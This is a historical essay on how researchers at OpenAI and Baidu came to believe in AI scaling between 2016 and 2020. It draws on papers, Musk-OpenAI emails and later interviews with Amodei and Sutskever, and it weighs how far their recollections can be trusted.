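# How the belief in scaling formed inside AI laboratories, 2016 to 2020

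## What the belief in scaling claims, and where AI research stood in 2016

The belief in scaling is the view that artificial intelligence improves mainly because researchers train larger models on more data with more computing power, and that continuing to do so will bring the field most of the way to human-level AI. A small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, came to hold it between 2016 and 2020. In February 2016, however, two months after OpenAI's launch, its research director Ilya Sutskever told the co-chair, Elon Musk, in an email that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that massive computing clusters were worth getting but "play a less important role". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during a legal fight with Musk.

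By 2020 the same laboratory had trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all of its numbers at once. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) justified this size by showing that the error of language models had fallen smoothly as the models grew. The paper's list of contributions credits Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up models of this kind.

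### How a neural network trains

All of these models are neural networks, and one from 2012 is small enough to illustrate the terms. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), at the University of Toronto, built a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was later nicknamed AlexNet. The pixel values of a photograph pass through eight layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and outputs the results. The last layer produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. The weights are the network's parameters. AlexNet had 60 million of them, and their starting values were almost entirely random, so its first answers were worthless.

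Training turns those random numbers into useful ones. It needs data, in this case 1.2 million photographs that people had labeled by hand, and it needs a number to push down. That number is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Here N is the number of examples, and p_i is the probability the network gave the right answer on example i. A network that gives all 1,000 categories the same probability has a loss of about 6.9. The loss falls to about 0.7 if the network always gives the right category a probability of one half, and to zero if it always gives it a probability of one. A language model's loss has the same form, but the right answer is the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

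AlexNet learned to recognize objects such as leopards from photographs, without hand-written rules. Its training program ran 128 photographs through the network and computed the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then worked backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The program adjusted all 60 million weights slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, then repeated the process with the next 128 photographs. One pass through the whole collection took about 9,400 of these steps, and training took many passes.

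Compute is the amount of arithmetic that all this requires, or the hardware that performs it. AlexNet needed five to six days on two GPUs, graphics chips that do many calculations at once. For language models, Brown and colleagues estimated the amount from first principles. Each token costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter on its way forward through the network, and the backward calculation costs twice as much again. That gives

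$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The estimate leaves out an operation called attention, which usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Training a model with 125 million parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.25 × 10²⁰ operations, and training one with ten times the parameters on the same tokens takes ten times as many.

Scaling means raising parameters, data and compute together while keeping the method roughly the same. AlexNet shows the problem with raising only one of them. Each training label picked one category out of 1,000, which supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million photographs supplied about 12 million bits, which is not much for setting 60 million parameters. The network overfitted, meaning that it did well on its training photographs at the expense of new ones. To counter this, Krizhevsky and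 colleagues shifted and mirrored the photographs, which enlarged the collection 2,048-fold but with highly repetitive images, and switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at every training step. More photographs would have worked better. A larger network needs more data, and both increase the compute required for training.

### Four claims inside one belief

Somebody who believes in scaling may believe any of the following, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

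1. More compute improves results.
2. The improvement is predictable, so that a series of small training runs shows how well a much larger run will do.
3. Compute matters more than new ideas.
4. Existing methods, given enough scale, would reach human-level AI.

By 2016, few people who worked on neural networks would have disputed that more compute improves results, a claim that two training runs of different sizes can support. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already written that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In the O'Reilly interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever said his doctoral work had convinced him that a very large, deep network trained on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed".

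Showing that scaling is predictable takes more evidence. Somebody has to train models at many sizes, fit a curve to the results, and then train a model well beyond the end of the curve to test the prediction. Even a researcher who is right about the curve can have little idea what the next model will be able to do. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that the point at which a model learns arithmetic or programming is very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easy to predict and a particular day is hard.

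Ranking compute above ideas is harder still, because the two rarely change one at a time. In AlexNet, using two GPUs allowed twice as many filters in each convolutional layer as a one-GPU version had. This cut the top-5 error (the share of photographs for which the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses) by 1.2 percentage points. A small design change, to the way neighboring neurons damp one another, cut it by the same amount. The change that the Toronto group ranked as most important was a simpler fixed function inside each neuron. It made training several times faster, and without it they could not have experimented with networks of that size. Because this new idea worked by making the available compute go further, it is hard to credit AlexNet's success to hardware or ingenuity alone.

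Only building human-level AI could settle the claim that existing methods plus scale would reach it. The claim extends a trend on the tasks people have tried to everything a person can do. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives the purest form of the claim, that intelligence is simple neural units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale nobody could yet reach. Brown and colleagues, the team behind GPT-3, claimed much less that year, concluding that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" of adaptable, general language systems.

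The four claims run from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A researcher could think that compute matters more than ideas and also that its benefits arrive in unpredictable jumps. People often accept the weakest claim and reject the strongest, and Sutskever in early 2016 is the clearest example. He thought large networks trained on a lot of data would succeed, and he wanted the clusters. In the same email he named unsupervised learning (learning from raw data without labels), transfer learning (using what one task teaches on another) and lifetime learning as problems the field still had to solve before it got AI. He added that computers might also be too slow, but that there was no way to tell. Somebody in that position buys machines but puts hiring first. He already believed that bigger networks do better, so evidence of it would not have changed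 his mind.

### The field from 2012 to 2016

Before 2012, most computer vision researchers designed their systems by hand. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the AlexNet work, told Communications of the ACM that a person chose which features of an image should matter, such as redness, and the computer learned only how much weight to give each one. It might learn, for example, that a red object was more likely to be a car than a refrigerator. Neural networks that learned their own features, layer by layer, had excited researchers in the 1980s and then disappointed them. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues blamed the failures of the 1980s on a shortage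 of labeled data and, above all, of computation.

AlexNet won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest, with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. Because of this margin, much of the vision community adopted neural networks, but the result did not show which part of the method to copy. The AlexNet paper contained support for the view that the field needed more GPUs and photographs, and also for the view that it needed better network designs.

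Translation came next, and its success seemed to owe more to design. Deep networks like AlexNet could not turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2014) got around this with two LSTMs, networks that take in a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The first compressed the English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second generated the French sentence from that list. The method assumed very little about the structure of language, a quality that people who favor scaling value. But it was also a new architecture, and it made possible a task that a larger AlexNet could not have done.

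Sutskever explained these successes in general terms to an interviewer, as Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* records. He said that the data determine which connections in the network are best, and that with a large dataset a simple learning algorithm will find a good network. But the method that worked was supervised learning, which needs a correct answer for every example, and most of the world's text and images do not come with one. That explains why he listed learning without labels among the missing pieces in 2016.

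There was little theory behind any of this. *Deep Learning oral traditions*, Gradient Flow's write-up of a talk by Sutskever and a second speaker, reports that both conceded the excitement rested on empirical evidence. Networks of eight to ten layers worked well, but there was little theoretical reason why that depth should be the best. The speakers still predicted that large ten-layer networks could match humans at any perceptual task that takes a person a tenth of a second. That bold claim covers tasks such as glancing at a photograph, but not writing a proof.

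Most researchers expected progress beyond perception to come from new architectures. Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that researchers had believed human-like generalization required complicated architectures and fancy algorithms, and that this belief drove much of their work. He was arguing against them, so his description may be somewhat unkind, but OpenAI's first public statement fits it. In that December 2015 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever described deep learning as designing architectures that data can then shape into many different algorithms. OpenAI (2015) reported $1 billion in commitments and expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of it over the next few years. If its founders had thought compute was the bottleneck, they would probably have planned to spend faster.

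They also had a practical reason to care less about clusters. In a June 2017 email update that OpenAI has released, Sutskever explained that until recently a big cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments side by side without making any single large experiment much faster. A university group could therefore keep up with Google. Large models did exist, and Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 LSTM language model with more than a billion parameters, but the field had no shared conviction that it should pursue size.

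### The laboratories and the people

OpenAI was a small nonprofit facing much richer competitors. On launch day Musk wrote to the founding staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that recruiting the best people mattered most, according to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google had two strong groups: Google Brain, its in-house deep-learning team, and DeepMind, a company founded in 2010 that Google had since bought. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had 600. The Chinese search company Baidu also had an AI laboratory, where a group under Andrew Ng worked on speech recognition.

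Sutskever had come to OpenAI from Google. Greg Brockman, formerly the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built the first GPT language model and first showed that such models can learn a task from a few examples in their input. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish, an OpenAI researcher, first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving.

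Amodei came to AI from another field, and his first job in it was in Ng's group at Baidu. He told Patel that his assignment there was simply to build the best speech recognition system possible, and that he had a lot of data and GPUs to do it with. A postdoctoral researcher at a university, he said, had to make a mark by inventing something.

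## What Amodei and Sutskever later said about how they came to believe it

Since 2023 Amodei has told several interviewers how he came to believe in scaling, and the date he gives has changed. All of these interviews took place after GPT-3 had succeeded, when he was chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company he and six colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020.

The earliest of the Amodei interviews cited here is his August 2023 conversation with Patel. In September the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted his conversation with Midha, one of its partners, as *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). In early 2025 he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), and later that year the newsletter Big Technology interviewed him for a profile (Big Technology, 2025). He returned to Patel's podcast in February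 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

| When he spoke | To whom | His date for the belief | What he said convinced him |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Patel | Gradually, 2014 to 2017 | Speech recognition, then the same pattern elsewhere |
| September 2023 | Midha | 2019 | GPT-2 |
| Early 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | 2019 and 2020 | Trends measured on cheap models |
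| 2025 | Big Technology | His time at Baidu, from November 2014 | "Very smooth trends" in speech recognition |
| February 2026 | Patel | Same hypothesis since 2017, but about 50/50 in 2019 | Work across several areas of AI, then language models |

Much of the variation in Amodei's dates comes from the questions he was asked. Patel asked how far back his views went, which anyone would answer by starting at the beginning. Midha asked what had made him so confident in scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute, and that question leads people to look for a turning point. The dates also refer to different claims. At Baidu, Amodei saw more data and larger networks improve results in a regular way on one task. By 2017, as he tells it, he thought this was true across AI and that little else mattered. He describes expecting the method to go most of the way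 to human-level AI only when he talks about the language models of 2019.

Amodei's accounts conflict more seriously on how sure he was. GPT-2 could pick up English-to-French translation from a few examples in its input, though it translated terribly. Amodei told Midha that his group saw this as the start of something without limit, because predicting the next word was such a rich task that scaling it up "just absolutely has to work". In 2026 he told Patel that he wasn't sure when he first saw the scaling in 2019. He called it "a 50/50 thing" and said he had claimed only that success was much more likely than anyone thought. He may have been certain that GPT-2's successors would improve but undecided about whether they would reach human level, though he did not draw that distinction in either interview. The 50/50 figure probably deserves more weight, since it makes him look less prescient.

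Amodei considered even odds enough to act on. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future Anthropic co-founders measured the trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. He said OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the hypothesis, though many people inside and outside the company did not. Big Technology's report that the leaders gave him 50 to 60% of the company's compute to build GPT-3 supports his account.

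### Speech recognition at Baidu

Big Technology reports that Amodei switched from theoretical physics to biology as a doctoral student and was studying proteins in and around tumors at Stanford when he applied to Baidu, where Ng had a budget of $100 million. The team did not know what to do with a biologist until one member, Greg Diamos, read his code and urged the others to hire him.

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he ran simple experiments on Baidu's speech system, which used a recurrent neural network. He added layers, trained the network for longer, watched how soon it overfitted, and tried new recordings with fewer repeats. He kept seeing the same patterns. He called this beginner's luck, because he did not know that other researchers thought differently, and he assumed at first that the patterns held only for speech.

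A paper from the time supports his memory of the patterns. In December 2015, a few days before OpenAI's launch, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) published *Deep Speech 2*, which described Baidu's system for recognizing English and Mandarin. They measured its word error rate: the number of words the system inserted, dropped or got wrong, divided by the number of words spoken. With 120 hours of English speech to learn from, the system had an error rate of 29.2% on ordinary recordings. With 1,200 hours the rate was 13.8%, and with 12,000 hours it was 8.5%. The team called this a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor, and put the gain at about 40% less error for every tenfold increase in data. That corresponds to

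$$\text{error} \propto (\text{hours of speech})^{-0.22}$$

because 10 raised to the power −0.22 is about 0.6. The measurements are a little less tidy than the formula: the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%.

The team also varied the size of the network. One type of network had an error rate of 10.6% with 18 million parameters, 9.1% with 38 million, and 7.8% with 100 million.

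So Amodei's recollection of Baidu is accurate where a reader can check it. However, the measurements cover only one task, and the team did not fit a curve to small runs and then test it on a far larger one. The team also changed the network's design. For example, it adapted batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, to recurrent layers. A reader of *Deep Speech 2* could reasonably have concluded that both size and design mattered.

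Diamos remembers the finding as Amodei does. He told Big Technology that it was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life, although he too was speaking ten years later.

### "The models, they just want to learn"

Amodei credits Sutskever with leading him from a fact about speech to a general belief. The two met just before OpenAI started, he told Patel, and one of the first things Sutskever said to him was "The models, they just want to learn. You have to understand this." Amodei compared the remark to a Zen koan, a puzzling saying that Buddhist students meditate on, and said he "became enlightened".

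Sutskever gave Amodei no new evidence, but what he said led Amodei to see the speech results as one case of a broader pattern. Amodei concluded that a network will learn if researchers give it good data and enough room and avoid numerical mistakes, so their job is largely to remove obstacles. He says he then tried the idea on many things up to 2017 and kept finding the same pattern, including in the video game Dota and in robotics.

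Many researchers thought robotics was a counterexample to scaling, since robots had not improved in the way that image recognition had. Amodei thought that robotics merely lacked data, and that the usual trends appeared within the data it had. He may well be right, but a believer in scaling can blame almost any disappointing result on a shortage of data. Looking for the trend within a small dataset is a fair way to test his explanation, but Amodei gave Patel no figures from such a test.

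The story of the koan also relies on Amodei's own account, given eight years after the event. The closest check on it is an email Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016, within months of meeting Amodei, which listed learning without labels among the missing ideas. The email does not contradict Amodei, because Sutskever could have believed that models want to learn without knowing what to teach them. But it suggests that Amodei took the remark to mean more than Sutskever was ready to claim at the time.

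Amodei did not go straight to OpenAI after the remark. Big Technology reports that Musk invited him to the dinner in Menlo Park that led to its founding, but that he was unsure about the new organization and went to Google Brain instead. He joined OpenAI ten months later, in 2016, and first worked on safety.

### The Big Blob of Compute document

Amodei says that he wrote the belief down in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in 2026 that it dealt with AI in general, at a time when researchers were working on robotics, game-playing and reasoning as separate problems, and that he still held the view in it. The hypothesis was that clever techniques and new methods do not matter very much, and that only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

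1. Raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data. Amodei's example was GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. That changed only when OpenAI collected text from across the web for GPT-2.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning a training target that a model does not exhaust as it grows. Predicting the next word is one, and researchers use it in pre-training, the stage before they adapt a model to particular tasks. Another is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards. The reward can be objective, such as a correct answer in mathematics, or more subjective, such as a person's rating.
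6. Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a workable size. A number that grows by 10% at each of 100 layers ends up almost 14,000 times larger, and one that shrinks by 10% at each layer nearly vanishes.
7. Conditioning, which concerns how evenly the loss responds to changes in the weights. If it is very sensitive to some weights and hardly sensitive to others, a training step that suits one group is far too large or too small for the other.

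Amodei mentioned the last two together and did not say exactly how the document separated them. Both are about numerical stability, which he compared to smooth, laminar flow in a fluid.

The items on the list overlap, since training the same model for longer also uses more compute. The list has no separate entry for model size, and it omits network design except where that affects numerical stability. Omitting network design is probably the most disputable part of the hypothesis. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that if scaling ever stalled, the wrong architecture might be the reason, and that LSTMs and other recurrent networks would have improved at a different rate because they have trouble using information from far back in a text.

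The date of the document is uncertain. Amodei put it in 2017 but said that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He also said that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, appeared a couple of years after the document, which fits 2017 better. Amodei may have been thinking of results seen inside OpenAI before publication, since he told Patel in the same interview that Radford was working on GPT-1 in 2017. Or he may have written the document in mid-2018 and misremembered the year.

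Those few months matter because in 2017 the document would have been a forecast, made when language models had given little support for it, while in the summer of 2018 it would have followed the result that, by his 2023 account to Patel, "really solidified and convinced" him about language.

A dated copy would settle the question, but neither one nor any mention of the document from 2017 or 2018 appears to be public. The idea was in circulation by August 2023, when Patel opened an interview with Amodei by asking why throwing "big blobs of compute" at a wide range of data produces intelligence. Amodei's advice in that interview about good data, enough room and sound numerical conditioning matches several of the seven factors. He therefore did not make up the list for the 2026 interview, but this evidence traces it back only to 2023.

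### Sutskever's account

Sutskever has been better at explaining why others did not believe in scaling than why he did. In October 2022, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he talked with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, about the obstacles to building GPT-3 five years earlier.

Building GPT-3 meant overcoming three obstacles. The first was compute, since training took thousands of GPUs for weeks, along with the techniques to train a single network on all of them. The second was the lack of a network that could make good use of so much compute. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, solved this because it handles long sequences, is comparatively easy to train and runs fast on GPUs. GPT-3 could use about 2,000 words of preceding text, while recurrent networks, by Sutskever's estimate, had never managed more than about a hundred.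 The third obstacle was realizing that building such a model was a good idea. Sutskever said that in theory larger networks with more data should do better, but that this is "not easy to believe in", and that believing it was a major part of the advance.

He gave Greenberg two reasons for the disbelief. Researchers who work closely with a system feel its limitations so keenly that they intuitively believe it will never overcome them. They also found building datasets dull and preferred inventing algorithms, so they competed on the same established datasets for years. A larger network needs more data, so on a fixed dataset it does little better than a small one, and a researcher who tests it there will conclude from an honest experiment that size does not help.

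The point about fixed datasets fits Amodei's account of his luck at Baidu, where he could increase data and model size together. *Deep Speech 2* describes him and his colleagues doing this. The point is the most useful part of either man's testimony because it explains how competent people could draw different conclusions from the same networks.

Greenberg also asked why Sutskever and his OpenAI colleagues had thought otherwise. Sutskever said this was much harder to answer, and talked about the doubters. When Patel asked a similar question, Amodei said he did not know, and that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random".

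Amodei and Sutskever differ on the value of new ideas. When Greenberg read Sutskever a passage from "The Bitter Lesson", Sutskever agreed with much of it but did not want to overstate its message. He said that what matters is really good simple methods that scale. He counted the transformer among them, as a method researchers invented that made better use of compute. Amodei's seven factors include no comparable invention.

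In November 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in an episode titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tinkered with ideas to see what gave interesting results. An age of scaling followed from roughly 2020 to 2025, after the scaling laws and GPT-3 had persuaded everyone to build larger models. He said companies saw scaling as a low-risk way to spend money, because more data and compute would reliably produce a better model, while a research project might produce nothing. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought the field was returning to research, now with very large computers.

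Nearly everything Amodei remembers falls within the period Sutskever called the age of research. The two accounts are compatible, since Sutskever was dating when the whole field took up scaling and Amodei was dating his own change of mind. But Sutskever's periods leave out the minority who believed in scaling before 2020, including Sutskever himself, whom the GPT-3 team credited as an early advocate. His view in 2025 is in some ways closer to his 2016 email than to Amodei's hypothesis, because in both he wanted large computers and thought that important ideas were missing.

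### How far to trust these memories

All the interviews took place after scaling had succeeded, and this affected the interviewers' questions. Patel began by calling Amodei one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. Midha asked about a time when everybody else thought it was "crazy talk". A person answering questions like these is encouraged to tell a story with a clear beginning and steadily growing confidence, and can easily forget the doubts he had along the way.

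Amodei's later accounts include some of his doubts and mistakes. He told Midha that he was very surprised by GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs, because Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the text his team had collected. He told Patel that in 2020 he had wondered whether to keep scaling language models or start adding reinforcement learning, and that most of his theories about the future had turned out wrong. These admissions make the rest of his account more believable, but they also show that his belief in 2020 was less definite than the one he describes now.

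Selection bias is harder to correct for. Many researchers in 2015 must have had strong views about what would drive AI, and those who turned out to be wrong are rarely asked how they formed them. They include anyone who saw a smooth curve in one field and wrongly expected it to continue everywhere. If enough people hold strong views, some will be right by luck, and their recollections will sound much like those of people who had good reasons. Amodei's confidence in 2017 is therefore weak evidence that the belief was justified then. The error rates in *Deep Speech 2* are better evidence, though for a narrower claim about speech recognition.

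Both men also have a financial interest in the history they tell. Midha recalled that Amodei, when he was about to start Anthropic, told him it would take $500 million to get going. Investors had to believe that larger models would keep improving, and a founder who had been right about this early gave them a reason to invest. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, come to $900.9 billion, and each of the seven founders plans to sell about $250 million of shares in the public offering. Sutskever has the opposite interest. His company has much less compute than the largest laboratories, so it benefits if investors think that ideas have become the scarce resource. This doesn't show that either man is misremembering, but it is a reason to trust Amodei more when he admits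 to even odds and Sutskever more when he acknowledges the importance of scale.

The founders could have told their story more formally in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its public offering. It carries legal liability for material misstatements, which a podcast generally does not. According to Liang (2026), in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the filing opens with a letter in which the seven founders call AI one of the most far-reaching technologies in human history. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew ten main points from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and none concerns how the founders came to believe in scaling. He describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

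## What OpenAI wrote at the time: emails, plans and funding decisions

Sutskever changed his mind about computing power between February 2016 and June 2017, and emails he sent Musk in both months survive. Unlike the recollections he and Amodei gave years later, the emails are dated, and he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out.

The emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had paid for. His lawyers filed some of the founders' correspondence as evidence, and OpenAI published more of it on its blog. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* attributes Sutskever's emails about computing to the blog and an important 2018 email by the researcher Andrej Karpathy to the court files.

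Each side published what helped its case. OpenAI wanted to show that its research had created a need for billions of dollars and that Musk had agreed, while Musk wanted to show that the others had used a charity to get rich. The collection covers money and control well, because each side had a reason to publish what the other left out, but it covers research poorly. It contains no argument between two OpenAI scientists over whether larger networks would keep improving, and neither side would have gained from publishing one. Nearly all the writers were founders or Musk's aides, and none of the emails are by Amodei or Radford.

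### Sutskever's change of mind

Sutskever's February 2016 email listing the missing ideas was a reply to Musk, who had written that night that getting a machine to learn concepts "doesn't sound super hard" and that linking many deep networks was probably part of the answer. Sutskever also told him that the field was doing "pretty badly with language" and that powerful ideas came from top people. OpenAI's spending reflected that last view. Two days later Brockman wrote to Musk that founding staff were paid salaries of $275,000, and Musk told him to go higher for new hires.

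In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the terms of a deal in which Microsoft would sell OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. He explained that OpenAI had hoped for donated spare capacity, but that the team wanted more certain access. Musk was disgusted by a clause requiring OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and Microsoft dropped it. Nobody in that exchange suggested that computing would decide whether OpenAI succeeded.

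On June 12, 2017, in the first of a series of updates for Musk, Sutskever wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." He gave no source for the figure, which is probably best read as emphasis. He was comparing one big, fast experiment with many run side by side, not dividing the credit for progress between computers and ideas.

Distributed training had made the smallest cluster that could compete 10 to 100 times larger. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of CPUs on one experiment, which could then be 100 times bigger than a single machine allowed and take about as long. OpenAI had seen the benefit while training a program to play Dota 2. Sutskever reported that a single experiment now used thousands of CPU cores and that adding more improved the program's play. This was only for the one-on-one version, with very small networks.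 He expected the full game, with five players on each side, to need experiments at least ten times larger, and asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

In June 2017 Sutskever's case for scaling rested on a new engineering technique and one project in his own laboratory. This fits the common account that the belief in scaling came from experience. But his evidence was more limited than the measurements Amodei had made at Baidu, because Sutskever reported only that more compute helped, not by how much.

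### "The business of building AGI"

A month later, on July 12, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a more general argument under the subject line "The business of building AGI". He began by claiming that the simplest early idea in AI, the neural network, had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He then observed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer than that, researchers cannot hold all the details in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they simply train a bigger model. The largest model on which anyone is likely to make a breakthrough therefore depends on the hardware:

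$$\text{largest practical run} \approx \text{GPUs working together} \times \text{speed of each} \times \text{7 to 10 days}$$

People will wait only so long for an experiment to finish, so progress has to come from using more GPUs and faster hardware. Sutskever thought both were about to increase sharply. Facebook had recently shown that 256 GPUs could train an image network almost 256 times as fast as one, and he expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four to five years.

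He wrote that AI was not just "a hardware game", any more than physics is a game of particle accelerators. But he thought no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on slow computers, just as none would reveal how the universe works with too small an accelerator. He wrote that all past failures might have come from computers being too slow. He had mentioned this only in passing in February 2016, but seventeen months later it was his main explanation for the history of the field.

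He asked Musk for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which he estimated would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He said OpenAI would have to raise its hardware spending exponentially every year after that, but he believed somebody could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

### The ideas he still thought were missing

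Sutskever wrote in the July email that "several key ideas" were still missing, so the email was not purely a statement of the scaling worldview. The list of missing ideas was no shorter than it had been in 2016. He did not know how to get a system to use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, such as moving from counting to multiplying to word problems. He also did not know how to build systems that are curious, discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or adapt to situations unlike those in their training.

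By 2017, Sutskever had changed his view of how researchers would find the right algorithms. He wrote in an email that, judging by history, the algorithms would be found once researchers had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He expected a larger computer to help people invent methods that would supply the missing abilities, whereas people who hold the scaling worldview expect a larger version of an existing method to acquire them. The difference affects whom a laboratory hires, and in the same email he asked to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 because OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

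He also had in mind a different route to AGI from the one OpenAI eventually took. In June he described self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself, as "a key path to AGI". The agent's opponents are always about as good as it is, so it always faces a challenge, and the best strategy can be immensely complex even when the game's rules are simple. Sutskever called this getting "something out of nothing". In July he predicted that researchers would find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in a competitive simulation with many agents.

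Self-play generates its own training data, so a person who expected it to lead to AGI would have wanted computers much more than text. Sutskever asked for no data in either email. He mentioned language in June only as something that simulated agents might develop among themselves, and in July in a forecast about chatbots. Yet he and Radford had published a striking result about a language model that April, and Google researchers posted their paper on the transformer on June 12, the date of his first update. The last lines of the July email are blacked out, so he may have mentioned language models there, but he left them out of his plan for reaching AGI.

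### How the forecasts turned out

In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a theorem that had long gone unproven, and AI systems should consistently win programming competitions. He also expected convincing chatbots by then, though none that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

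By July 2020 nobody had solved robotics, no neural network had settled a famous open problem in mathematics, and people still won the programming competitions. The forecast about chatbots came closest, although language had no place in his plan for reaching AGI. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper that May, could keep up a plausible conversation for a while, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

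The shorter-range promises in the 2017 emails show the same optimism:

| Promise | When Sutskever made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one-on-one Dota in one month | June 12, 2017 | OpenAI's program beat leading players on August 11, after two months |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples (images altered to fool a network) by the end of August | July 12, 2017 | Nobody solved the problem that year or for years afterward |
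| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube in September | July 20, 2017 | In December 2018 Altman still described this as a demonstration planned for early 2019 |
| 120 staff by January 2019 | July 12, 2017 | OpenAI's new company had around 100 in March 2019 |

OpenAI came close on the game and the hiring, and missed badly on robots and on the reliability of image recognition. The misses count against the idea that Sutskever knew in 2017 what more compute would achieve, but not against scaling laws, since he had not fitted curves to measurements of robot hands or theorem provers and nobody at OpenAI had published such laws yet. He was also wrong about hardware. No chip got ten times faster every year, and Nvidia's main data-center GPU of 2020 was only several times faster than its 2017 predecessor. Larger training runs depended more on buying additional chips than he had expected, which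 made them more expensive.

### Two views on the same night

The clearest statement of the scaling worldview in the emails comes from Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who had since left. In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to help his car company, Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and he recruited Karpathy from the group that did the work.

On January 31, 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading deep-learning conference. Google had submitted 83 and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and asked Karpathy what he would do. Karpathy replied late that night that he strongly suspected compute would be necessary to reach AGI, and "possibly even sufficient". He wrote that progress in AI seemed to come mainly from "compute, data,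 infrastructure", because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He argued that any laboratory could copy a newly published algorithm almost at once, but that an algorithm achieved little without scale.

Karpathy went well beyond Sutskever in suggesting that compute might be sufficient, in which case there may be no missing ideas to look for. He also counted data among the causes of progress, which Sutskever had not done in 2017. But he used the word "suspect", and he based his view on the field's history, not on a tested prediction.

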